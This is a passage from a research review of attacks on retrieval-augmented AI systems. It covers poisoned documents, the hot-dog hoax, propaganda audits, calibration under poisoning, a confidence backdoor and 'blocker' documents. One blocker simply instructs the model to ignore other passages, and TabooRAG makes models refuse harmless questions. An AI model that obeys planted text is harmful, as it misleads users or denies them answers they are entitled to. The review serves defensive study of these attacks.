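Hu and colleagues warn against taking reassurance from this. They built an attack that takes both obstacles into account, and with one short text per question it succeeded 88% of the time on the same system. Rewording the questions reduced its success rate by only 7%. When the system rephrased both the question and the retrieved passages before answering, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time. It also succeeded 86% to 92% of the time on models it was not designed around, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator who tested a system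 only with the older attacks would therefore underestimate the danger. The models tested are older than those in use at the end of 2026, which may respond differently.

All of these experiments begin with the false text already in the database. On the open web, an attacker must first get a search engine to find the page and rank it highly, but for some subjects this takes almost no effort.

### The hot-dog hoax

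In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page put Germain first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

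Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the hoax. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or slower to pick up the page, so Claude's answer is weak evidence that it could resist such a hoax.

Germain's page met both of PoisonedRAG's conditions, and making it took no technical effort or knowledge of the retriever or the model. Nobody else had written about the subject, so a search on it would lead to Germain's page, and the page answered the question directly.

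The systems answered differently after the story came out. When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview replied that none were known for it. When pressed, it described a case of misinformation about a journalist but would not name the journalist. ChatGPT said it had no data and listed well-known reporters as hypothetical champions. After more questions, it brought up Germain's claim, dismissed it as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to the page and to later coverage.

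Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI still named Germain as champion. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested a reason. By then the BBC had published Germain's account of the hoax, and several blogs had written about it. This coverage mentioned the original claim, even where it said the claim was false, and probably made it more prominent in searches than the rival one. If so, the debunking helped the hoax beat a newer one, even though it also gave ChatGPT the material to reject the original hoax when pressed.

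Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by their skill with hula hoops. During the interview, the host searched Google for the ranking, and the AI Overview described the fictional officers as real. Whatever had changed Google's answers about hot dogs had evidently not fixed the general weakness.

### Nothing to disagree with

A retriever ranks the texts it has and returns the best matches, even if they are poor, unless its developer sets a minimum score. A search on an obscure subject therefore still returns passages, and if only one page covers the subject, all the model's information about it comes from that page. People don't write articles to say that technology journalists don't hold hot-dog championships, so a search had no accurate page to return alongside Germain's.

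Researchers call this a data void, a topic on which reputable sources are scarce and poor ones fill the search results. It is the opposite of the benchmark's large expansions, which contain many true texts and a few false ones. Most checks an agent might run are useless in a data void. When an agent has only one source, it can't find a contradiction, so a rule that makes it stop when sources conflict never applies. Repeated sampling doesn't help either, since every run reads the same page.

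The agent could still learn something if it searches for a second, independent report and finds none. Suppose a real championship would leave such a report online 90% of the time, and an invented one only 5% of the time. The chance of finding none is then 0.10 if the championship is real and 0.95 if it is invented, so by Bayes' rule the odds that it is real fall to about a ninth of what they were.

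The lack of a second source is much weaker evidence against a claim when the subject is obscure but ordinary. The true opening date of a small railway bridge might appear on a second page only 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a false date. Finding no second page would then multiply the odds that the date is true by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so the agent should lower its confidence only slightly. An agent that distrusted every claim with a single source would reject Germain's championship, but it would also doubt many true facts about small towns. The agent needs to estimate roughly how much coverage a true claim would have attracted, which is harder than judging whether two pages agree.

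Germain gives similar advice. An AI tool should be reliable on Plato's main ideas, because countless sources agree on them. It is less reliable on product recommendations, local businesses and recent news, where someone may also profit from a false page. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Gizmodo mentions a brand of cannabis gummies that got AI tools to say, falsely, that its products have no side effects.

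Search companies can do something to make planting such pages less profitable. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that on 15 May 2026 Google added a line to its spam policies to make clear that they also cover AI-generated answers in its search engine. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google called this a clarification of existing rules. The policy gives Google grounds to act against manipulative pages, but Google first has to recognise them, and a page with one plausible false claim may look like any other.

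### What audits of the Pravda network found

Germain used one page, but an organisation can publish thousands. The best-known example is a Moscow-based network called Pravda. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to American Sunlight Project figures cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network writes more for chatbots than for human readers. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

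Later audits found a much smaller effect. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. Each chatbot was asked every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, but only four cited a Pravda link in support of a false claim.

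The study also criticises NewsGuard's audit. NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its rules for classifying the answers, and it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. The study adds that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The researchers think data voids explain their results better than a successful campaign to influence the models does. Links to the Pravda network appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that the mainstream press had not covered. If the network had succeeded in shaping what chatbots generally say, its links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. But both explanations could be true, because an organisation that wants to influence chatbots could look for data voids and fill them. The researchers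 also acknowledge that people may create some voids deliberately.

The low rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Each of the 13 questions accounts for 32 answers, so a single question that fooled every chatbot every time would alone have produced a rate of 7.7%. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims presented the network's stories as one side of conflicting reports. Such an answer might lead readers to doubt a well-established fact even if they don't believe the false claim.

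*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 answers from four chatbots about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. About 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state, but only two of the links led to the Pravda network. Answers to neutral questions cited state-linked sources 11% of the time, compared with 24% for questions that asked for evidence to support a pro-Russian view. An agent's own search could therefore be part of the problem, since searching for support for a claim makes it more likely to find the people who spread it.

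More recent results are also fairly reassuring. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher estimates mainly to small samples of models and questions.

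### Sites that imitate local news

Audits of American election coverage found much higher rates. In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of 168 answers from seven chatbots, summarised in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that imitated a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

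NPR found something similar in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. In 19 answers, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of sites that look like local newspapers. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

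These figures don't contradict the low rates for Russian propaganda, because they measure something else. The election audits counted citations, and a partisan site can be accurate in every sentence. For example, McCann may well have had the most detailed plan. The distortion comes from what the site leaves out, which a model won't detect by checking each statement.

The amount of competing coverage probably also matters. Journalists and fact-checkers have written a great deal about the war in Ukraine, so a chatbot that retrieves a Kremlin story is likely to retrieve a rebuttal too. Few reporters cover a candidate's views on affordability in one Michigan district, so 16 articles may be a large part of what has been written. An honest competitor would be retrieved only if it published on the same narrow question, while the network's operators can always add more sites. Each of the ten candidates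 that NPR examined was also the only subject of a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. A search could therefore return what looked like two separate publications supporting the same person.

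## How confident models are when the evidence is poisoned

Several experiments in 2026 measured how false documents affected models' confidence as well as their accuracy. In most of them, confidence fell much less than accuracy did, and in some it rose. An operator can tell an agent to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, such as 80%, and pass everything else to a person, but this stops a poisoned answer only if the model's confidence in it is below the threshold.

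### Overconfidence without an attacker

Search can make a model overconfident even when nobody has tampered with the sources. Xuan and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model: one that answered from memory, one that could call a tool, and one that they had also trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They averaged each version's confidence in its wrong answers, using only the questions that all three versions got wrong.

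| Question set | Tool | From memory | With the tool | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search was still useful, since the trained version answered 43.1% of Natural Questions correctly with it, compared with 15.5% from memory. But when it was wrong, it was more confident than before. The code interpreter reduced confidence in wrong answers, but only to 87% to 89%, which is still far too high.

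Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which shows the model that something is wrong, although a program that runs can still give a wrong answer. A search engine returns results for almost any query, whether or not they answer it. The model may then treat whatever it finds as the answer, especially if the passages share words with the question.

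This explanation is plausible, but Xuan and colleagues did not test it. They also used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the difference could come from the subject instead of the tool. A better test would give a model both tools for the same questions, or have the search engine report when it finds nothing relevant.

Liu and colleagues provide some indirect support from an experiment in which they gave models a passage containing the right answer, then added two more passages. When the added passages were unhelpful, the models' average stated confidence rose, even if those passages were irrelevant to the question. More text apparently made the models more confident regardless of its content. They also found that four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4 with ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia.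 Models are therefore often overconfident even before an attacker plants false documents.

### When some of the passages are false

Liu and colleagues also added two passages supporting a wrong answer to the one true passage. This conflict should have made the models less sure, but their average confidence stayed close to its level with the true passage alone, and their calibration became much worse. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell by about 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for a version of it trained to reason. The models seem to have picked one answer and stated their confidence as if the passages had agreed.

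Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, report that poisoning can even raise a model's confidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from 2Wiki, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. Each question came with either five genuine passages or three genuine passages and two PoisonedRAG texts, and the model answered each version ten times. With the false texts, its answers had a higher average token probability and were more similar to one another. They call this "blind confidence". It affects both token probabilities and repeated sampling, two common ways to measure uncertainty.

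The choice of questions may explain part of the result. With genuine passages, the model had to combine facts from several articles, whereas a PoisonedRAG text states its answer directly. Copying an answer is easier than working one out, so a true passage that stated the answer might also have raised the probabilities, but Ren and colleagues did not test this.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured confidence by the tone of the answers. Yigit-Sert tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions about common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. Yigit-Sert counted how often a model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly from memory.

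| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 of 3 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 of 3 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 of 3 | 57% | 56% |

The high rates in the top row show that the clean passages were also a problem. An automatic search chose them, and some were probably incomplete or irrelevant.

Yigit-Sert scored each answer by hand as 0 if it was hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.61 points higher on average with three false passages than with three clean ones, and Llama's scored 1.59 higher. One false passage raised GPT-4o's average by 1.17 and Llama's by 0.87. The scale stops at 2, so GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged at most 0.39 with clean passages, which means at least six in ten of them were hedged. With three false passages, most of its wrong answers were definite.

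This is a large change in tone, but it is based on only about 28 wrong answers from GPT-4o with clean passages and 42 with false ones. The two groups also contain different questions, so some of the apparent increase may come from new, confidently wrong answers rather than from the same answers becoming more confident.

### Top marks for wrong building rules

A more recent model gave similar results on a practical subject. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a system that answers questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The attack added five false passages for each of 75 of the 150 test questions. The system answered every question three times and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

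| | Clean documents | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Share of those that were right | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| ECE | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.489 |

The model did become less sure, since it gave fewer answers the top rating. But if a rating of 5 counts as 100% and a rating of 4 as 75%, as in the thesis, its average confidence fell only from about 98% to 93%. The lower ratings also did not help identify the errors. The AUROC was 0.489, about what random ratings would give, so answers rated 4 were roughly as likely to be right as those rated 5.

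These figures include the 75 questions that the attack did not target. For the targeted questions alone, top-rated answers were probably right less than 61.6% of the time. False passages made up about 42% of the references cited in answers to those questions, so they had not displaced the true rules, and the model's input usually included genuine text as well.

The wording of the answers gave little sign that accuracy had fallen. In another part of the thesis, which used a different attack, poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers that stated a rule firmly, with words such as "must" and no hedging, fell by only 4.3 points.

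### False comments and fast decisions

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose an action without writing out their reasoning. Developers use these fast decision models to control web browsers because they answer in a fraction of a second and give each possible action a probability. At least one company that makes them trains the probabilities to be well calibrated.

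Li and colleagues built 1,440 pages, each with a few numbers, a simple calculation, buttons for the possible answers and a comment from an outsider. The comment was harmless in one version of the page, gave a false result in another, and misstated what the numbers meant in the third. The researchers class this as prompt injection, but the misleading comments contained false claims, not commands, and the correct numbers stayed on the page in every version. The table gives accuracy followed by mean confidence.

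| Model | Harmless comment | False result | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% / 93% | 37% / 83% | 37% / 76% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% / 95% | 80% / 86% | 27% / 80% |
| Luna Decisions | 79% / 77% | 34% / 79% | 45% / 55% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% / 90% | 43% / 89% | 40% / 79% |

All four models were very well calibrated when the comments were harmless, with an average ECE of 0.026. When the comments were false, the average rose to more than 0.36. Jev 1.13, for example, had a mean confidence of 76.0% but was right 36.6% of the time when the page contained a false meaning. Good calibration on honest pages was therefore a poor guide to how the models would do under attack.

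The results also vary a good deal. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted comments that gave false results, and its confidence stayed within six points of its accuracy. Luna Decisions became much less confident when a comment misstated what the numbers meant, as one would hope. Neither model resisted both kinds of comment.

### Does confidence rise or fall?

Ren and colleagues found that confidence rose under poisoning. Liu and colleagues found that it hardly changed when passages conflicted, and in He's study it fell slightly. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, mean confidence fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and false comment.

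Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Yigit-Sert compared wrong answers with other wrong answers, while Li and colleagues averaged over all answers, right and wrong. Both results could hold for the same model. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its right answers and 50% sure of the few it gets wrong. An attack then turns many of the right answers into wrong ones, and the model is 80% sure of those. It is now more confident in its wrong answers than before, but less confident on average.

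The studies also measured confidence differently. Ren and colleagues used the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which partly reflect how predictable its wording is. The study by He used the model's own rating of its confidence, and Li and colleagues used the probability of a single choice. No experiment applied all of these measures to the same model and the same false documents, so the evidence can't show which is most reliable.

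Ren, Liu and Yigit-Sert and their colleagues relied largely on models from 2024 and early 2025, most of them small. The models that He and Li and colleagues tested are from 2026, but they are fast, cheap ones. There is little data on how confident the strongest current models are when their sources are poisoned. In the models tested, confidence usually fell by much less than accuracy, so a user who relied on it would have trusted too many wrong answers.

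### What a confidence score leaves out

A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the agreement among its repeated samples all depend on the retrieved passages, so all three roughly measure how strongly those passages support one answer. If the passages agree that a bridge opened in 1878, all three can be high even though it opened in 1887.

The user wants to know something else, namely how likely the answer is to be true. That also depends on whether the passages are honest:

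chance the answer is right = h × c + (1 − h) × d

Here *h* is the chance that the passages are honest on this point, *c* is the chance that the answer is right if they are honest, and *d* is the chance that it is right if they aren't. Suppose *c* is 0.95 and *d* is 0. If *h* is 0.99, the answer has a 94% chance of being right. If *h* is 0.5, the chance is about 48%. At best, the usual measures estimate *c*, but an attacker lowers *h* and can leave *c* unchanged.

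A model may have some information about *h*. It may recall the right answer, or detect that a claim is implausible or that two passages conflict. Li and colleagues found signs of this. Among the tasks that a model got right with a harmless comment, a false comment lowered the probability of the correct action in 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model and the comment. But the probability often fell so far that a wrong action ranked first, with high confidence.

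A further result suggests that confidence depends on what the retrieved text says rather than on what is true. In He's thesis, a separate model checked each sentence of an answer against the passages it cited. When those included false passages, the checker's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.21, meaning it was usually more confident about wrong answers than right ones. The false passages did support the wrong answers, so checking an answer against its sources catches a model that has misread them but doesn't catch a false source.

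The effect of task difficulty depended on what the comment misstated. When it misstated the meaning of the numbers, Jev 1.13 made confident errors (wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence) on 66% of the easiest tasks and 11% of the hardest, among tasks it got right with a harmless comment. It could do the arithmetic reliably on the easy tasks, so it reliably worked out the wrong answer from the false premise. When the comment gave a false result instead, confident errors rose from 26% on the easiest tasks to 65% on the hardest, apparently because the model relied on the comment when it couldn't easily do the calculation itself.

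An attacker can also give a model a reason to dismiss conflicting evidence that might otherwise cause doubt. In three small case studies, He added forged notices saying that an amendment had changed a building rule. The model had seen both the original and false values, but all 18 answers repeated the false one and said that it had replaced the original. Many also correctly quoted the original value as the old rule.

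### Why a higher threshold doesn't help much

An operator who worries about wrong answers might raise the threshold from 80% to 95%. This works if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, since the filter then removes a larger share of them. In terms of odds,

odds that an accepted answer is wrong = odds before filtering × (share of wrong answers kept ÷ share of right answers kept)

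The table shows how many right and wrong answers the filter would accept out of 1,440, calculated from the details Li and colleagues report about Jev 1.13.

| Threshold | Harmless comment | False result | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,365 right, 75 wrong | 530 right, 910 wrong | 527 right, 913 wrong |
| 80% | 1,242 right, 9 wrong | 228 right, 696 wrong | 114 right, 586 wrong |
| 95% | 1,089 right, 2 wrong | 20 right, 464 wrong | 33 right, 317 wrong |

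With harmless comments, the 80% threshold filters answers very well, keeping 91% of the right ones and only 12% of the wrong ones. When the comment misstates the meaning of the numbers, the same threshold keeps 22% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones. Filtering therefore raises the odds that an answer is wrong from about 1.7 to 1 to about 5.1 to 1. A 95% threshold rejects more errors but also nearly all the right answers, and nine in ten of the remaining answers are wrong.

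This is probably because the model's right answers are now the ones in which it didn't follow the comment, and going against the comment lowered its confidence. Its wrong answers include many in which it followed the comment with fairly high confidence. An operator who had tested the filter only on honest pages would expect fewer than 1 in 100 answers accepted at the 80% threshold to be wrong, but under this attack 84 in 100 would be.

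The building-rules system shows a milder version of the problem. If it gave only its top-rated answers, it would withhold a quarter of all its answers, and 38% of the rest would still be wrong. Its ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, so this filter would mainly remove useful answers.

Confidence thresholds can catch some errors. When a false meaning made Luna Decisions switch from a right answer to a wrong one, its confidence in the wrong answer was below 80% in 84% of cases, so an 80% threshold would have caught most of these errors. But the model was confident in most of the errors that false results caused, and an operator can't assume an attacker will choose the kind of falsehood that the threshold catches.

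### Earlier attacks on confidence itself

Earlier researchers attacked confidence in other ways, by altering a model's weights or its prompts. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, put a backdoor into four open models by fine-tuning them on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When a question contained a hidden trigger, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the options. The training also aimed to keep its top answer the same. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on 97% to 100% of test questions. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered only the prompts, for example by replacing words with synonyms. This lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers.

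Both attacks need more access than planting a document does. Zeng and colleagues had to retrain the model, and Obadinma and Zhu changed the user's question or the developer's instructions. Both were also designed to lower confidence, whereas a convincing falsehood in a poisoned source can leave it high as a side effect. The two studies show that an attacker can target confidence directly, and Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse.

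### Time to think, and advice to be careful

Fast decision models save time by skipping the reasoning that might expose a false claim. Li and colleagues tested this on 48 of their tasks with Luna Decisions and GPT-6 Luna, which share an underlying model. GPT-6 Luna can write out some reasoning before it answers. Both models had instructions to weigh outside comments against the original records. With false comments on the page, Luna Decisions was right 38.5% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 95.8%. GPT-6 Luna used fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average, and its average response took 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for Luna Decisions.

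Reasoning accounts for only part of this gain. GPT-6 Luna still got 68.8% with its reasoning switched off, so the two systems must differ in other ways. The tasks also favoured a model that could reason, because the correct numbers were on the page and it could redo the sum. It could not check a bridge's date this way if it had read only a false one.

Across all 1,440 tasks, the instruction to weigh the comments made false results less effective against all four fast models but made false meanings more effective against three of them. For Jev 1.13, the success rate with false meanings rose from 60.7% to 66.7%, perhaps because the instruction led the model to take the comment more seriously as evidence. Telling Jev 1.13 to ignore outside comments altogether worked far better, reducing the overall success rate from 61.6% to 10.1%, but an agent that searches the web can't follow that rule.

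### Looking inside the model

Ren and colleagues tried to detect poisoning from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They added up the attention that went to each retrieved document, adjusted for its length, and converted the totals into shares. They then calculated the entropy of those shares, which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated:

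entropy = −(sum over documents of share × log of share)

In poisoned cases, attention tended to concentrate on the false documents, and the entropy of the attention was lower. For example, if five documents each get 20% of the attention, the entropy is 1.61. If two of them get 45% each and the other three share the remaining 10%, it falls to 1.06.

Their detector, D-SCAN, combines several measures of this kind in a simple classifier. It separated poisoned from clean cases with an AUROC of 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on Musique. With one answer per question instead of ten, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.88. D-SCAN also worked on attacks that had failed to change the answer. Asking a model directly whether passages were poisoned gave less consistent results. On 2Wiki, Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54, while Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.85 and a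 newer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters reached only 0.57.

The attention results are promising because they don't depend on the model sounding unsure. But Ren and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG texts, always two among five documents, on questions that need several articles to answer. A question that one honest page answers completely might also concentrate the model's attention and set off a false alarm. An attacker who knew about the detector might evade it by spreading the falsehood over more documents. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, and companies that sell models through an interface generally don't provide it.

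### Training models to state better confidence

Another approach is to train the model to report its confidence more accurately. Xuan and colleagues rewarded their search agents for right answers and penalised them for confidence in wrong ones. In one version of the reward, right and wrong answers both earned nothing if the model gave 0% confidence. With this version, the small Qwen model's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%, apparently because wrong answers lost too little reward. A version in which any right answer earned more than any wrong one reduced the ECE to 0.30 and kept accuracy at about 45%.

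Nobody had poisoned the sources in those tests. An agent trained on uncorrupted search results can learn how often such results mislead it. If an attacker then plants documents for one question, that rate no longer applies to that question.

Liu and colleagues trained models on bad passages more directly. Their method, NOVA, teaches a model to judge whether each passage is useful before it answers. If the passages conflict, the model should answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them. It should ignore irrelevant passages, and answer from memory if none of the passages helps. The researchers had each model generate many answers to questions with a mixture of true, false and unhelpful passages. They then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 answers that followed these rules and had well-matched confidence.

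Across four models and four question sets, NOVA reduced the average ECE from 0.41 to 0.30 and raised the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, reduced the ECE to 0.35. Training on only the answers and confidence figures, without the reasoning about passages, did not help on average. The models therefore seem to have learned something about judging passages, not just to state lower confidence. With passages from an ordinary retriever, the average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

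An ECE of 0.30 is still poor, since Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the threshold above which calibration is unsatisfactory. A language model also wrote the false passages on request, and nobody adapted them to defeat the training. The rule about conflicts can apply only if the model encounters a conflict. PoisonedRAG often filled nearly all the retrieval slots with texts that gave the same false answer, and the attacker's page may be the only one on an obscure subject.

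The rule can also make a model discard a correct answer when an attacker creates the conflict. Suppose the model's memory of the bridge is vague, and it retrieves an accurate page that gives 1887. If an attacker adds a page that gives 1878, then under the rule, the model should disregard both pages and fall back on its vague memory. Its low confidence would then match what it remembers, even though it had already found the correct answer.

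## False uncertainty: blocker documents and agents that cannot finish

Some attackers want an agent to give no answer. A restaurant owner may want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, and someone with a criminal record may want a search assistant to find nothing about it. Both can succeed by making the system doubt evidence that would otherwise have settled the question, without convincing anyone of a falsehood. A refusal also arouses less suspicion than a wrong answer because it contains no claim to check.

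### One blocker among five passages

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) is the first systematic study of such attacks, which they call jamming. The attacker adds one "blocker" document to a RAG system's database. The retriever returns it along with four genuine passages, and the model then declines to answer a question it answered before.

The attacker tried to make the model refuse by replying that it lacked the information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that it would have to say something false or misleading. Models often refuse for these reasons without any attack. The attacker could send questions to the system, see its replies and edit the planted document, but could not see the other documents or find out which retriever or model the system used. The attacker also needed to know the exact wording of the question.

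The researchers made blockers in three ways. The simplest was an instruction to ignore the other passages, an ordinary prompt injection that succeeded on up to 90% of questions. Blockers written by another language model mostly contained no instructions and succeeded much less often, on 1% to 53% of questions. The third method used trial and error. A program repeatedly changed the document and kept the changes that brought the system's reply closer to a refusal. The table gives this method's success rates for two question sets, two retrievers and the three types of refusal.

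| Model | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58–72% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51–60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28–45% |

These percentages exclude questions that the system had declined before the attack but include those it had answered wrongly, so replacing a wrong answer with a refusal also counts as a successful attack.

More genuine passages helped a little. With ten retrieved passages instead of five, the attack's success rate fell from 66% to 51% for Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna-7B. Blockers made for one model worked poorly on others, with success rates of at most 19% among the six models above and at most 13% on eight larger or proprietary ones. Blockers made specifically for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better, blocking three, one and three questions respectively, but the researchers tried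 only ten.

### What safety scores missed

Shafran and colleagues compared their results with scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that tests models on properties such as privacy, toxicity and resistance to altered inputs. Of the three models compared, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score and was the easiest to block. The researchers suggest that a model's score partly reflects its reluctance to say anything unsafe, and that blockers exploit the same reluctance.

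The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a correlation, and the benchmark had tested a different version of Mistral-7B. Two other benchmarks also ranked Llama-2-7B as the safest or joint safest, while a third ranked it below other models in some tests. The results show that a model with a good safety score can still be vulnerable to jamming, but they are weaker evidence that safety training causes the vulnerability.

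### From gibberish to plausible documents

Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that their trial-and-error method produces documents that are "easy to detect", since much of the text is gibberish. A standard way to detect gibberish is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

The blockers had an average perplexity of about 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. Rewording the user's question also worked well as a defence, reducing the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. But even without an attack, rewording made the system stop answering 5% to 14% of the questions, though it also began to answer some that it had previously declined.

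In later tests, the success of these attacks depended heavily on the database. In their poisoning benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that the three jamming methods succeeded on 59% to 87% of the standard Natural Questions set, but on only 1% to 5% when the database contained many more texts with the right answer. Judging by its retrieval scores, the benchmark appears to have planted several texts per question instead of one, which made it a harsher test than the original. Defences that change the prompt or the retrieval process worked better against jamming than against false answers. *TrustRAG* (2025) reports that its own defence protected Llama-3.1-8B from the 2024 attack.

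Newer models also resist the original blockers better. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the trial-and-error method on GPT-5.2 and blocked 21.5% of Natural Questions. When a filter screened new documents for injected instructions, the method blocked 5.0%.

They then built a new attack, TabooRAG, that still works on these models. Its documents read like ordinary reference text, with no gibberish or commands, but they present the subject of a harmless question as risky, so the model's safety training leads it to decline. With one document per question, the attack kept GPT-5.2 from answering 76.3% of Natural Questions queries, and 73.1% after the same filter. Across nine models and three question sets, it blocked between 46% and 94.5% of questions.

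These documents also worked well against other models. Some developed using only Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to different companies training their models to treat similar things as unsafe. If they are right, switching to another company's model gives an operator little protection.

Genuine evidence protected the model less than the benchmark might suggest. GPT-5.2's retriever returned the planted document for 82.4% of the questions, and the model refused about 93% of the time when it had that document. The attack still worked when the researchers gave the model every passage known to contain the right answer. In the benchmark, genuine passages seem to have helped mainly by keeping planted ones out of the results, and they may help much less once a model has read a convincing reason to refuse.

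A system can also fail without refusing. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted documents that led models to discuss a question fluently without answering it. For example, a model asked where the song "Hotel California" came from might talk about the song and mention conflicting accounts, but never commit to one. One planted document per question produced such non-answers 80% to 98% of the time across three question sets and three models, based on another language model's scores of how useful the replies were. Standard refusal classifiers detected almost none of these non-answers.

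Perplexity did not help much either. On Natural Questions, it separated the planted documents from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. On financial questions, the planted documents had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so a filter would have tended to remove the genuine ones. The three models in the main test, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, date from 2023, and the researchers tested newer models only on a small scale. Hedged wording can also lead agents to reject true claims, an effect the POTEMKIN experiment examines.

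### LoopTrap: work that never seems finished

An agent that works in steps also has to decide when to stop. In most production systems the model makes this decision itself, either by judging its progress or by making no further tool calls. Text an attacker has planted can therefore affect the decision.

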